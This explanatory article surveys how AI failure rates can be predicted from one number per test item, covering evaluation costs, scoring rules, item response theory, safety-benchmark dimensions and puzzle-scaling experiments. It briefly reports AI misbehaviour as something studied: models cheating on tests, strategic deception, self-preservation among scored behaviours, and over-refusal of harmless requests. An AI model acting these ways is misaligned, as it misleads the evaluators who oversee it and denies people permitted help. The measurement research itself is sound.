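# Predicting AI model failure rates from a single number about the test input

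## What it means to predict failure from one number

Failure prediction, in AI evaluation, means estimating how likely a model is to fail at a task before it attempts the task. Ordinarily, evaluators measure a failure rate by running the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and counting the failures. Failure prediction estimates part of that result from the tasks alone. People who write tests can use such predictions to leave out tasks that every model passes or every model fails. People who use models can use them to decide which jobs to keep for themselves, and for them predictability can matter more than the average score. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night, while the other fails less often overall, but at random. The first system is safer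 because a human can take over at dusk.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 new programming tasks that the model hasn't been run on, and knows one number about each, such as how many minutes a skilled programmer needs for it. How much can the evaluator learn from that number about which tasks the model will fail, and would a longer description of each task add much?

The alternative, running every test, has become expensive because many current benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model call tools and act over many steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 one pass of a frontier model cost $715 to $935 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are bug reports from real Python projects, and up to $2,270 on a variant with images. A team that tunes an agent may repeat such a pass dozens of times.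 The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks, which took 21,730 agent attempts and about $40,000. Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that this paid for only one run per configuration. All these figures are rough, since *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found leaderboard costs that differed from token-based estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

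An *item* is one test input, which may be a question, a prompt, or an agent task together with its environment. A *scalar descriptor* is a single number attached to an item or a test set and used to predict failure. The *failure rate* is the share of attempts that fail, on one item or over a set of items. A failure may be a wrong answer or misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test the model was supposed to pass honestly.

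A failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt: an item that a model fails half the time has a failure rate of 1 in 32 if the model gets five independent tries and one success is enough. The rate is also an estimate, and its precision depends on how many answers are sampled. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, sampled 50 answers per question from small models but only 5 from a larger one, to save money. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with 5 answers and about 7 with 50. Failures can also result from faults in the test item. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, in which 59.4% had material faults in the tests or in the problem description.

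### Three targets

Work on failure prediction aims at three different quantities, and a descriptor that predicts one of them well can be poor at another.

The narrowest prediction is whether one model will fail one item. Researchers call a predictor built for this an assessor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines it as an external model that estimates a system's chance of success from features of the item, without running the system. To train assessors, Pacchiardi and colleagues gathered the right and wrong answers of 41 language models on 11,383 exam-style questions. They exclude any assessor that uses the model's answer, partly because getting that answer requires running the model.

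A broader target is an item's difficulty for models in general. The simplest measure is the average failure rate over many models. More often, researchers fit a logistic model in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and the item's difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer did this for 5,230 tasks, using the results of 497 agents. With either measure, the difficulty depends on both the item and the models tested. It is useful only if models tend to fail on the same items, which they do on some task sets. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. However, the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work, and such a wide range presumably raises the correlation.

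Difficulty for models also differs from difficulty for people, and the gap can change with a single model's settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained a simple predictor on the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem. The predicted difficulty for the model had a rank correlation with difficulty for students of about 0.65 at the model's lowest reasoning setting and about 0.45 at its highest.

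The remaining target is the failure rate over a whole test set. Researchers studied this for image classifiers before they studied it for language models. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) posed the problem of estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled pictures from the distance between those pictures and the training data. That distance describes the whole set, so it gives no prediction for any single picture. For language models, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to forecast the benchmark scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from a text description of each benchmark. On results from 2025 papers, the forecasts missed by an average of 14.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. That is a real improvement, but an error of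 15 points is too large for most decisions that depend on a score.

An evaluator who has a good risk estimate for every item can average them to get the failure rate of the set, but cannot work out the risk of each item from the failure rate alone. A 30% failure rate could come from a model that always fails on three items in ten, or from one that fails on every item three times in ten. A user could work safely with the first model by avoiding the items it fails on, but this would not help with the second, because every item is equally risky.

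Ranking models is a related but easier problem. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) distinguishes estimating one fixed model's accuracy across several test sets from ordering several candidate models on one test set. When Ndzomga predicted agents' full benchmark scores from a subset of tasks, the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 once the agents under test used a scaffold missing from the fitting data, but the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above. A method that orders agents correctly may therefore still give bad estimates of each agent's failure rate.

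### What each number costs

Scalar descriptors are appealing because they are often easy to compute, though some are not. In the table, *perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and *token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Among the properties of an environment, *pressure* is how strongly a scenario pushes a model towards misbehaviour, and *realism* is how hard it is to tell a test scenario from real use.

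| Scalar descriptor | How an evaluator gets it | What it requires | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Skilled people do the task against the clock, or a researcher guesses | No model | Often hours of paid work; minutes for a guess |
| Text length | Count characters or tokens | No model | Practically nothing |
| Difficulty setting in generated tasks | Read it off the generator, e.g. the number of digits in a multiplication | No model | Nothing, but only synthetic tasks have one |
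| Perplexity or token entropy | A language model scores the text | A model, no attempts | One pass over the text |
| Distance from familiar data | Convert the text to vectors and compare them with a reference collection | A model and reference data, no attempts | One pass, plus the work of assembling the collection |
| Environment property (pressure, realism) | The designer sets it, or people or a judge model rate it | No model if set or rated by hand; otherwise a model, no attempts | From nothing to one rating |
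| Past pass rate or fitted difficulty | Collect earlier models' results on the same item | Past results | Full attempts by several models |

Human completion time is unusually expensive to measure. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and still had to use researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks. Only successful attempts counted toward the time ratings, and of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or longer, 286 succeeded. One of the paper's authors, commenting under the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that timing cost over $150,000. If all of that went on the 148 timed tasks, it comes to about $1,000 per task. That is a drawback for a number meant to save money, but the evaluator pays only once and can use the times for every later model.

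Descriptors that need a model but no attempts take far less compute than running attempts. In Krsteski and Meyer's example of a 100-task benchmark, ten attempts at each task, with 100,000 tokens of context per attempt, take about 100 million input tokens. Their own features take about 4 million, 25 times fewer. Some of those tokens go to a step that is close to an attempt. They have a strong model reason about the task for up to 4,000 tokens, then measure entropy over the reasoning. The strong model never interacts with the environment, so this just barely qualifies as making no attempts.

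Past results are the most direct evidence of how likely a model is to fail a task, but they are least available where a prediction would help most. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) give the example of a draft benchmark whose tasks have no pass rates because no agent has attempted them. For an established benchmark, where pass rates exist, Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which shortens the benchmark by 44% to 70% and changes the ranking of agents little. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted task difficulties to models' past results and found that they track the logarithm of human completion time closely (R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the completion time by about 2.26. An evaluator can therefore estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed, provided that models have already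 tried them.

Evidence about whether an attempt will succeed can also appear partway through it. Shi and colleagues monitor an agent as it works and stop it when success or failure looks settled, which saved 26% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified. A descriptor available beforehand could save the whole attempt, if it predicts well enough.

Every scalar descriptor in the table, even one that takes no work to obtain, needs some results from the model or similar models to turn it into a failure probability. For example, knowing that a task takes a person 40 minutes gives a risk estimate only after someone has measured, on other tasks, how fast this model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Descriptors that take little work to obtain let the evaluator skip running the model on the new items.

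### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a predictor gives four items, A, B, C and D, failure risks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The model tries each item once and fails on B and D.

*AUROC* (some papers write AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Here, the failures B and D and the successes A and C form four pairs. B's risk of 0.4 is higher than A's 0.1 but lower than C's 0.6, and D's risk is higher than both A's and C's. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 3/4. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order matters, so halving all four risks would leave AUROC at 3/4. When the attempts come from several models, AUROC can also be high merely because some models are better than others, a problem that Krsteski and Meyer document.

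The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

(0.1² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.1²) / 4 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.185

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A predictor that gives every item a risk of 0.5 scores 0.25, so this one does better than a constant guess. Halving the risks doesn't change AUROC, but it raises the Brier score to about 0.259, which is worse than the constant guess. The scale of the Brier score also depends on how often the model fails. For a model that fails on one item in ten, a constant guess of 0.1 scores 0.09, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues warn against comparing raw Brier scores across models.

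*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 60% of the items with a predicted risk of 0.6 will fail. Four items are too few to test this, but they can illustrate the calculation. A and B have an average predicted risk of 0.25, C and D have an average of 0.75, and half of each pair failed, so in this sample the predictions are too extreme at both ends. Over all four items, the average predicted risk and the failure rate are both 0.5, so the predictor gets the overall failure rate exactly right even though it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

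*Rank correlation* suits the general difficulty of items, where the outcome is a failure rate rather than a single pass or fail. If the model tries each item ten times and fails 1, 7, 3 and 8 times on A, B, C and D, the observed order from easiest to hardest is A, C, B, D. The predicted order was A, B, C, D. Spearman's rho compares the two sets of ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. B and C are each one place off, so rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Like AUROC, rho does not measure calibration.

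None of these is quite what someone needs to decide when to rely on a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report how many items a user can give the model while keeping the failure rate under a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, the user in the toy example can give it only A, a quarter of the items, because adding B raises the failure rate to one half.

All of these scores overstate how well a predictor works if it is scored on items it was fitted to, so researchers keep some data back. A *held-out task* is an item they left out of the fitting data while keeping other items from the same benchmark. A *held-out benchmark* is one with no items in the fitting data. Ge and colleagues compare held-out tasks to the situation of a designer who has already run agents on part of a benchmark and wants to rate further candidates, and a held-out benchmark to that of a designer who is still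 drafting the benchmark. The 500 new programming tasks from the beginning could be either case, depending on whether anyone has run the model on tasks from the same source.

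## Latent difficulty scores: when one number per item is enough

Anyone who predicts failures from a scalar descriptor assumes that one number per item is enough. Researchers can test this assumption before they choose a descriptor by using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. They estimate the difficulty numbers that best explain a table of which AI models passed which items. These difficulties are *latent*, meaning they are not measured directly. If even these numbers predict failures poorly, text length or human completion time alone is unlikely to do better, because the latent difficulties are fitted to the results.

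### The Rasch formula

The simplest version is the Rasch formula, which gives each AI model one number, its *ability* θ, and each item one number, its *difficulty* b. It follows from an assumption about odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose model A's odds are three times model B's on some item. The assumption is that A's odds are also three times B's on every other item, and that every pair of models has a fixed ratio of this kind. The odds must then equal a factor that depends only on the model, divided by a factor that depends only on the item. Writing these factors as e^θ and e^b gives

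P / (1 − P) = e^(θ − b)

and solving for P gives

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model with ability 1 passes items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 73%, 50% and 27%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves them unchanged.

This is a strong assumption because it requires the order of items from easy to hard to be the same for every model, even if some models pass more items than others. The difference between a model's log-odds of passing item 1 and item 2 is (θ − b₁) − (θ − b₂) = b₂ − b₁, which doesn't depend on θ. So if item 2 is harder than item 1 for one model, it is harder for every model by the same amount in log-odds.

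An evaluator who knows the item difficulties can predict a new model's failures by running it on a few items, finding the θ that makes those results most likely, and computing σ(θ − b) for the rest.

### Adding numbers for items and models

The *two-parameter* formula gives each item a second number, its discrimination a:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The chance of success rises steeply with ability if the discrimination a is large and slowly if it is small. Take two items of difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and one with a = 0.5. A model of ability 1 passes them 88% and 62% of the time, and a model of ability −1 passes them 12% and 38% of the time, so which item is easier now depends on the model. As Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, a model with higher ability still has a higher predicted chance of success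 on every item if the discriminations are positive.

A three-parameter formula adds a floor c for lucky guesses: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). On a question with four options, c might be around 0.25.

*Multidimensional* IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a weight for each of them:

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d).

Here d sets how easy the item is overall. A word problem, for example, might put weight on two abilities, arithmetic and reading. With this formula, an item's difficulty depends on which abilities the model has, so a single number can no longer describe it.

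### A pair of models that no single difficulty fits

Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on item 1 and 30% of the time on item 2, and model B does the reverse. A's log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so the Rasch formula gives b₂ − b₁ = 3.04. For B it gives b₂ − b₁ = −3.04, so no pair of difficulties satisfies both.

In the maximum-likelihood fit of the Rasch formula, the predicted number of successes must equal the observed number for every model and every item. Each model averages 60% over the two items, and each item averages 60% over the two models, so the best fit predicts 60% in all four cases. It gets each model's overall failure rate right, at 40%, but doesn't show which item each model fails more often. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, while the true rates would give about 0.81. Its Brier score is 0.24, against 0.15 for the true rates.

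If the two-parameter formula puts A above B in ability, it can match item 1 exactly, but the best it can do on item 2 is predict about 60% for both models. A negative discrimination on item 2 would fix this, since higher ability would then lower the chance of success. Giving each model two abilities, one per item, would also fit perfectly. But a perfect fit to four success rates isn't evidence that either fix is right, and the more careful studies compare these formulas on results they didn't use for fitting.

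Real data contain something close to the counterexample. Luo and colleagues analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 250 yes/no puzzles about who is telling the truth. The model BgGPT was right on all 122 puzzles whose answer is "yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer is "no". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite results. A single difficulty scale would give both models about a 50% chance on a typical puzzle. The obvious explanation is that each model gives the same answer every time, but this is a guess because the records show only whether each answer was right.

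### How many abilities one benchmark needs

For ordinary capability benchmarks, one ability often seems to be enough. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted IRT to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including exam questions and school mathematics. They found that using two to five abilities within each benchmark did not consistently improve the fit over using one, though they give no figures for this comparison.

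The single fitted ability also predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill better than accuracy did. With ten random items, predictions based on ability missed by 14.1 places on average, and predictions based on accuracy missed by 20.0. With 500 items, the errors were 8.4 and 9.1, so knowing the items' parameters helps most when the test is short. All 102 models were pretrained without further tuning. Such models probably differ mainly in general strength, which makes one ability more likely to suffice than in a more varied group.

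Luo and colleagues tested a more varied group of models and found more structure. Two of their models, a variant of Phi-3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. This disagreement alone could occur on a single scale, since two equally able models will often disagree by luck on items that each passes half the time. The task scores are stronger evidence against a single scale. On a task about adjective order, the Phi variant scored 92% and the DeepSeek model scored 56%. On counting objects, the Phi variant scored 39% and the DeepSeek model scored 61%. With 250 items per task, gaps this large in opposite directions are very unlikely to be luck.

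Their method adds a map to the Rasch formula. Every model and every item gets a position in two dimensions, and the distance between a model and an item is subtracted from the log-odds of success. To test the map, they hid about a tenth of the results of 100 models and predicted them. They measured error as *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability predicted for the actual result. The comparison method already let each model's ability vary with each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still lowered log loss from 0.354 to 0.332 and the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105. Log loss fell in all ten splits, which overlapped. The hidden results came from the same models and items as the rest, so this doesn't show that the map would help with new models or items.

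Some of this extra structure may have little to do with skill. Items on the map often cluster by their correct answer. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and found stronger clustering when they scored the model's probability for the option's letter than when they scored its probability for the option's full text. The choice of scoring rule can therefore create what looks like another ability.

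For refusals, one ability isn't enough even within a single benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing, using the results of 81 models on 398 items. The best formula with one ability had a held-out log loss of 0.322. A formula with three abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, had a log loss of 0.258. This raised the typical probability given to the actual result from about 72% to 77%. Splitting the items by seven kinds of harm instead worked about as well (0.255), so the audit doesn't establish how many abilities there are.

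One of the comparisons overstates the benefit of a second ability. Going from one ability to two cut the two-parameter formula's log loss from 0.470 to 0.287. However, the plain Rasch formula, a special case of the two-parameter formula, reached 0.330 with one ability. The 0.470 must therefore reflect overfitting or a poor fit, and much of the apparent gain comes from correcting that problem.

Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces a protected text, as the copyright items test, depends mostly on what it memorised and has little to do with judging a request to be dangerous. When they removed these items, using separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than using a single ability in all five splits, but log loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. For the rest of HarmBench, relying on a single refusal scale therefore reduces predictive accuracy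 only slightly.

Stewart and colleagues also looked for items that are harder for one developer's models than for another's of the same ability. When they matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, pass rates still differed on 13 items. When they matched on the three separate abilities instead, pass rates differed on only one. The developers may therefore differ only in those three abilities, but the abilities were estimated from the same items that the comparison tests, and the researchers warn that the estimates could have absorbed real differences between developers.

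### Several benchmarks on one scale

A single scale can mislead more seriously when it covers several benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues tried fitting one ability to all six of theirs, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. During pretraining, the open model Amber-6.7B got worse at TruthfulQA, but its estimated ability on the shared scale rose. The fit hid the decline because it gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items on which success rises with general ability. Someone who used that scale to predict Amber's false answers would have expected fewer of them as training went on, but there were more.

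Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected the responses of 192 models to eight benchmarks, which cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, handling health questions where the harm depends on context, and telling the truth. For the 134 models with a valid score on every item, they compared fits with one to four abilities per model on 5,055 items. They fitted the items' parameters on four fifths of the models and computed how likely the remaining models' responses were, expressed as the natural logarithm of the probability and measured in nats.

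| Abilities per model | Held-out log-likelihood (nats) | Gain over one fewer ability (from unrounded values) | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | – | 66.0% |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% |

Gains of thousands of nats are overwhelming evidence that one ability does not fully explain the responses, but they are totals over 677,370 responses. The last column divides each total by the number of responses and converts the result back into a probability. Going from one ability to four raises this typical probability from 66.0% to 68.4%. With this much data, a test can reject a single scale that is only slightly wrong on average.

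The average hides large errors on some benchmarks. In a separate analysis of the abilities fitted to each benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three groups of benchmarks, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness have an overall correlation of 0.01, so a model's position on one barely predicts its position on the other. Individual benchmarks from the two groups can still be related. Models with high ability on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tend to have low ability on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

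Over-refusal is even harder to capture in a single safety score, because the conflict is within the refusal group. Models with high ability on HarmBench tend to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (the correlation is around −0.7). In the fit with one ability, HarmBench had a weight of +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard a weight of −0.64, which is the negative discrimination from the two-model counterexample. A single ability can handle this trade-off if the formula allows negative weights, but a plain average of the scores can't, because the two benchmarks partly cancel out. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models from 25 random items, the rank correlation with the full eight-benchmark average was 0.65. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised it to 0.82.

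Translating a benchmark can also change which items are hard. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters to fit difficulties separately for each language version of two benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* On one benchmark, 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the rank correlation of difficulties between pairs of languages averaged about 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu.

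Dhar and colleagues tested whether individual items changed in difficulty across languages. They first corrected for each language's overall difficulty, since making every problem harder by the same amount would not change their order. Relative to English, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the items in a multilingual version of the MMLU exam benchmark shifted significantly in difficulty. The average shift on the mathematics problems was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 24% or 76%. A difficulty score fitted on English results is therefore a poor guide to how hard some of the same items are in Swahili or Telugu, even though the mathematics is identical.

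### Whether discrimination is worth estimating

The two-parameter formula keeps one ability per model but needs two numbers per item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether all items in a benchmark could share the same discrimination, as the Rasch formula requires, and rejected this on all eight benchmarks. The fitted discriminations within a benchmark varied roughly tenfold. However, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter heavily, favoured the Rasch formula on seven of the eight. They attribute this to the size of the penalty and use the two-parameter formula throughout.

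Discriminations are hard to estimate from so few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked these items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical constraints that pull extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

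Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination also transfers less well than difficulty between languages. Across all 11 versions of the mathematics problems, agreement under the two-parameter formula was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They also used each formula to choose the most informative half of the items, then used those items to rank models left out of the fitting. On the exam benchmark, the rank correlation with the full test was 1.00 for items chosen with the Rasch formula and 0.83 for items chosen with the two-parameter formula. On the mathematics benchmark, there was little difference. Items do differ in discrimination, but with about a hundred models an evaluator may predict as well or better without estimating it.

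### The case for a single alignment score

Petrova and Burden (2026) reached a different view of safety results in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, most of them conversations in which behaving well has a downside. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, not flattering the user, and avoiding strategic deception. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

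They then looked for the weighted average of the 37 scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 60.2%, while the next independent average captured 7.8%. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive. Only self-preservation had a negative weight, and it was close to zero (−0.11). Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as one construct and compare it to the general factor in human intelligence tests. If they are right, one number per model would predict much of a model's misbehaviour across many kinds, including untested ones.

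The two sets of results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In the eight-benchmark study, a single factor also explained a large share of the variation in abilities (47%). A strong common factor can coexist with several weaker ones, and whether researchers report one dimension or three depends partly on what their method can detect.

An analysis of 24 models and 37 behaviours can't detect much. In random data of that size, chance can produce an average that captures about 14% of the variation, so a real second dimension that captured 10% would probably have gone unnoticed. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models than behaviours and call for replication with more models.

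The choice of models also matters. A developer that invests heavily in safety training probably trains against deception, manipulation and privacy violations at once. These behaviours would then rise and fall together across developers even if they had nothing in common inside the models. Petrova and Burden say they can't rule this out. General capability could have a similar effect. For the 19 models with a known score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, the score correlated with the alignment factor at 0.72.

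Differences in the items probably explain part of the disagreement too. In Petrova and Burden's rubric, a response must be both appropriate and helpful to get the top score, so a model that refuses everything should lose points throughout. HarmBench rewards any refusal, while OR-Bench-Hard penalises unnecessary ones. The tension between these two benchmarks is visible only because each scores a different kind of mistake. Averaging about 24 scenarios into each behaviour score also removes differences between individual scenarios, and the HarmBench audit found its extra dimensions in such differences.

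The way researchers score responses could bias the results in either direction. If one judge model scores everything, a model's general style may affect all 37 scores and make them look more alike. The eight benchmarks have the opposite problem, because their three groups line up with different scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as judge, the two in the contextual-harm group use text matching, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of trained scorer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues name the groups after their content, but some of the separation between them could come from the scoring.

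This objection applies less to the HarmBench audit, since the same two judge models scored every item and one ability still wasn't enough. The evidence for at least two dimensions in safety results looks stronger than the evidence for one, mainly because it rests on more models and on held-out predictions. The exact number is unsettled, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether it is two or three.

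### Why latent difficulty is a ceiling

A latent difficulty can't help with the 500 new programming tasks, because no model has attempted them. For tasks that models have attempted, it sets an upper limit on how well a number available before testing, such as the task's length, can explain the results. Suppose an evaluator predicts success as σ(θ − f(x)), where x is that number and f is any function. Then f(x) is one possible choice of b, and the maximum-likelihood fit has already found the choice that explains the results best. Human completion time, which tracks fitted difficulty closely on some task sets, and difficulty predicted from a task's features are both ways of estimating b before any model attempts the task.

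The ceiling is exact only for the results used to fit the difficulties, and a difficulty estimated from few attempts is imprecise. Under the Rasch formula, the standard error of b is at least about 2/√n after n models have tried the item once each, which is 0.2 for 100 models and 0.63 for 10. An error of 0.63 turns a 50% prediction into 65%, so with only ten past models an easily computed descriptor could still add something. The ceiling also applies only to predictors that give an item the same difficulty for every model. A description of which skills an item needs could beat it if the evaluator also knows which skills each model lacks.

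Fitted difficulties also go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty, because nothing in the data separates them. A new model stronger than all the earlier ones will solve some of these items and fail others, and the old difficulties can't predict which. Past attempts are therefore least informative about the hardest items, which the newest model is most likely to fail. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with results from new models.

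## Controlled experiments that vary one property of the task

Researchers who generate test items can give each item a number before any model attempts it, unlike researchers who fit latent difficulties. They pick one measurable property, such as the number of digits in a multiplication problem, generate many items at each value while keeping everything else the same, and plot the failure rate against that property.

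Varying one property of a task while holding the others fixed can show whether that property causes failures. In an ordinary benchmark, long items may also cover harder subjects, so a link between length and failure could have several explanations. If a researcher changes only the length and the failure rate rises by more than chance would explain, the length caused the increase. Researchers have also varied a task's difficulty in this way to see when models cheat. However, the result may hold only for the family of items that a single generator produces.

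### Four puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) applied this design to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. The tests used four puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | What the model must do | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
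| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding them or jumping over one of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

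Before the largest disk in Tower of Hanoi can move, the other n − 1 disks must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move back on top of it. If M(n) is the minimum number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

The models had to list every move. A simulator replayed the list, and a single illegal move failed the attempt, but a solution with more moves than necessary still passed. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models. On every puzzle, accuracy fell as the puzzle size n grew and then dropped to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles but almost none of the 9-disk ones. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek that don't write out long reasoning before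 answering did about as well on the smallest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and they also failed on the large ones.

Within each puzzle, sizes that take more moves are harder, but the number of moves doesn't predict difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. As a rough calculation, suppose a model solves half of the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 127 moves, and has the same risk of error on every move. That risk must be about 0.5%, because 0.9946 to the power 127 is about 0.5. The model would then solve 94% of 11-move puzzles, yet most of the reasoning models had already collapsed on River Crossing at that length.

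Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few of them in training. They didn't test this. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that solution length is the wrong measure because a simple rule determines each move in Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search among many options. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but Shojaee and colleagues point out that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi.

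### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen also disputed whether the collapses were real. The first version of the experiment included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so every model failed them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version and replied that most models already collapse at three pairs, where a solution exists.

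Lawsen's other objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before 9 disks, but argues that they were cutting their answers short. He cites outputs in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

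The position of the first error is evidence against this explanation. On 8-disk puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that only shortened its answer would list correct moves and then stop. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position the model had reached. With ten attempts per size, the model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

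Output limits therefore don't explain the collapse. The number of disks predicts failure when the model has to write out each move, but if Lawsen's program test holds up, it may predict almost nothing when the model can write a program instead. A failure curve measured with one answer format shouldn't be used for another.

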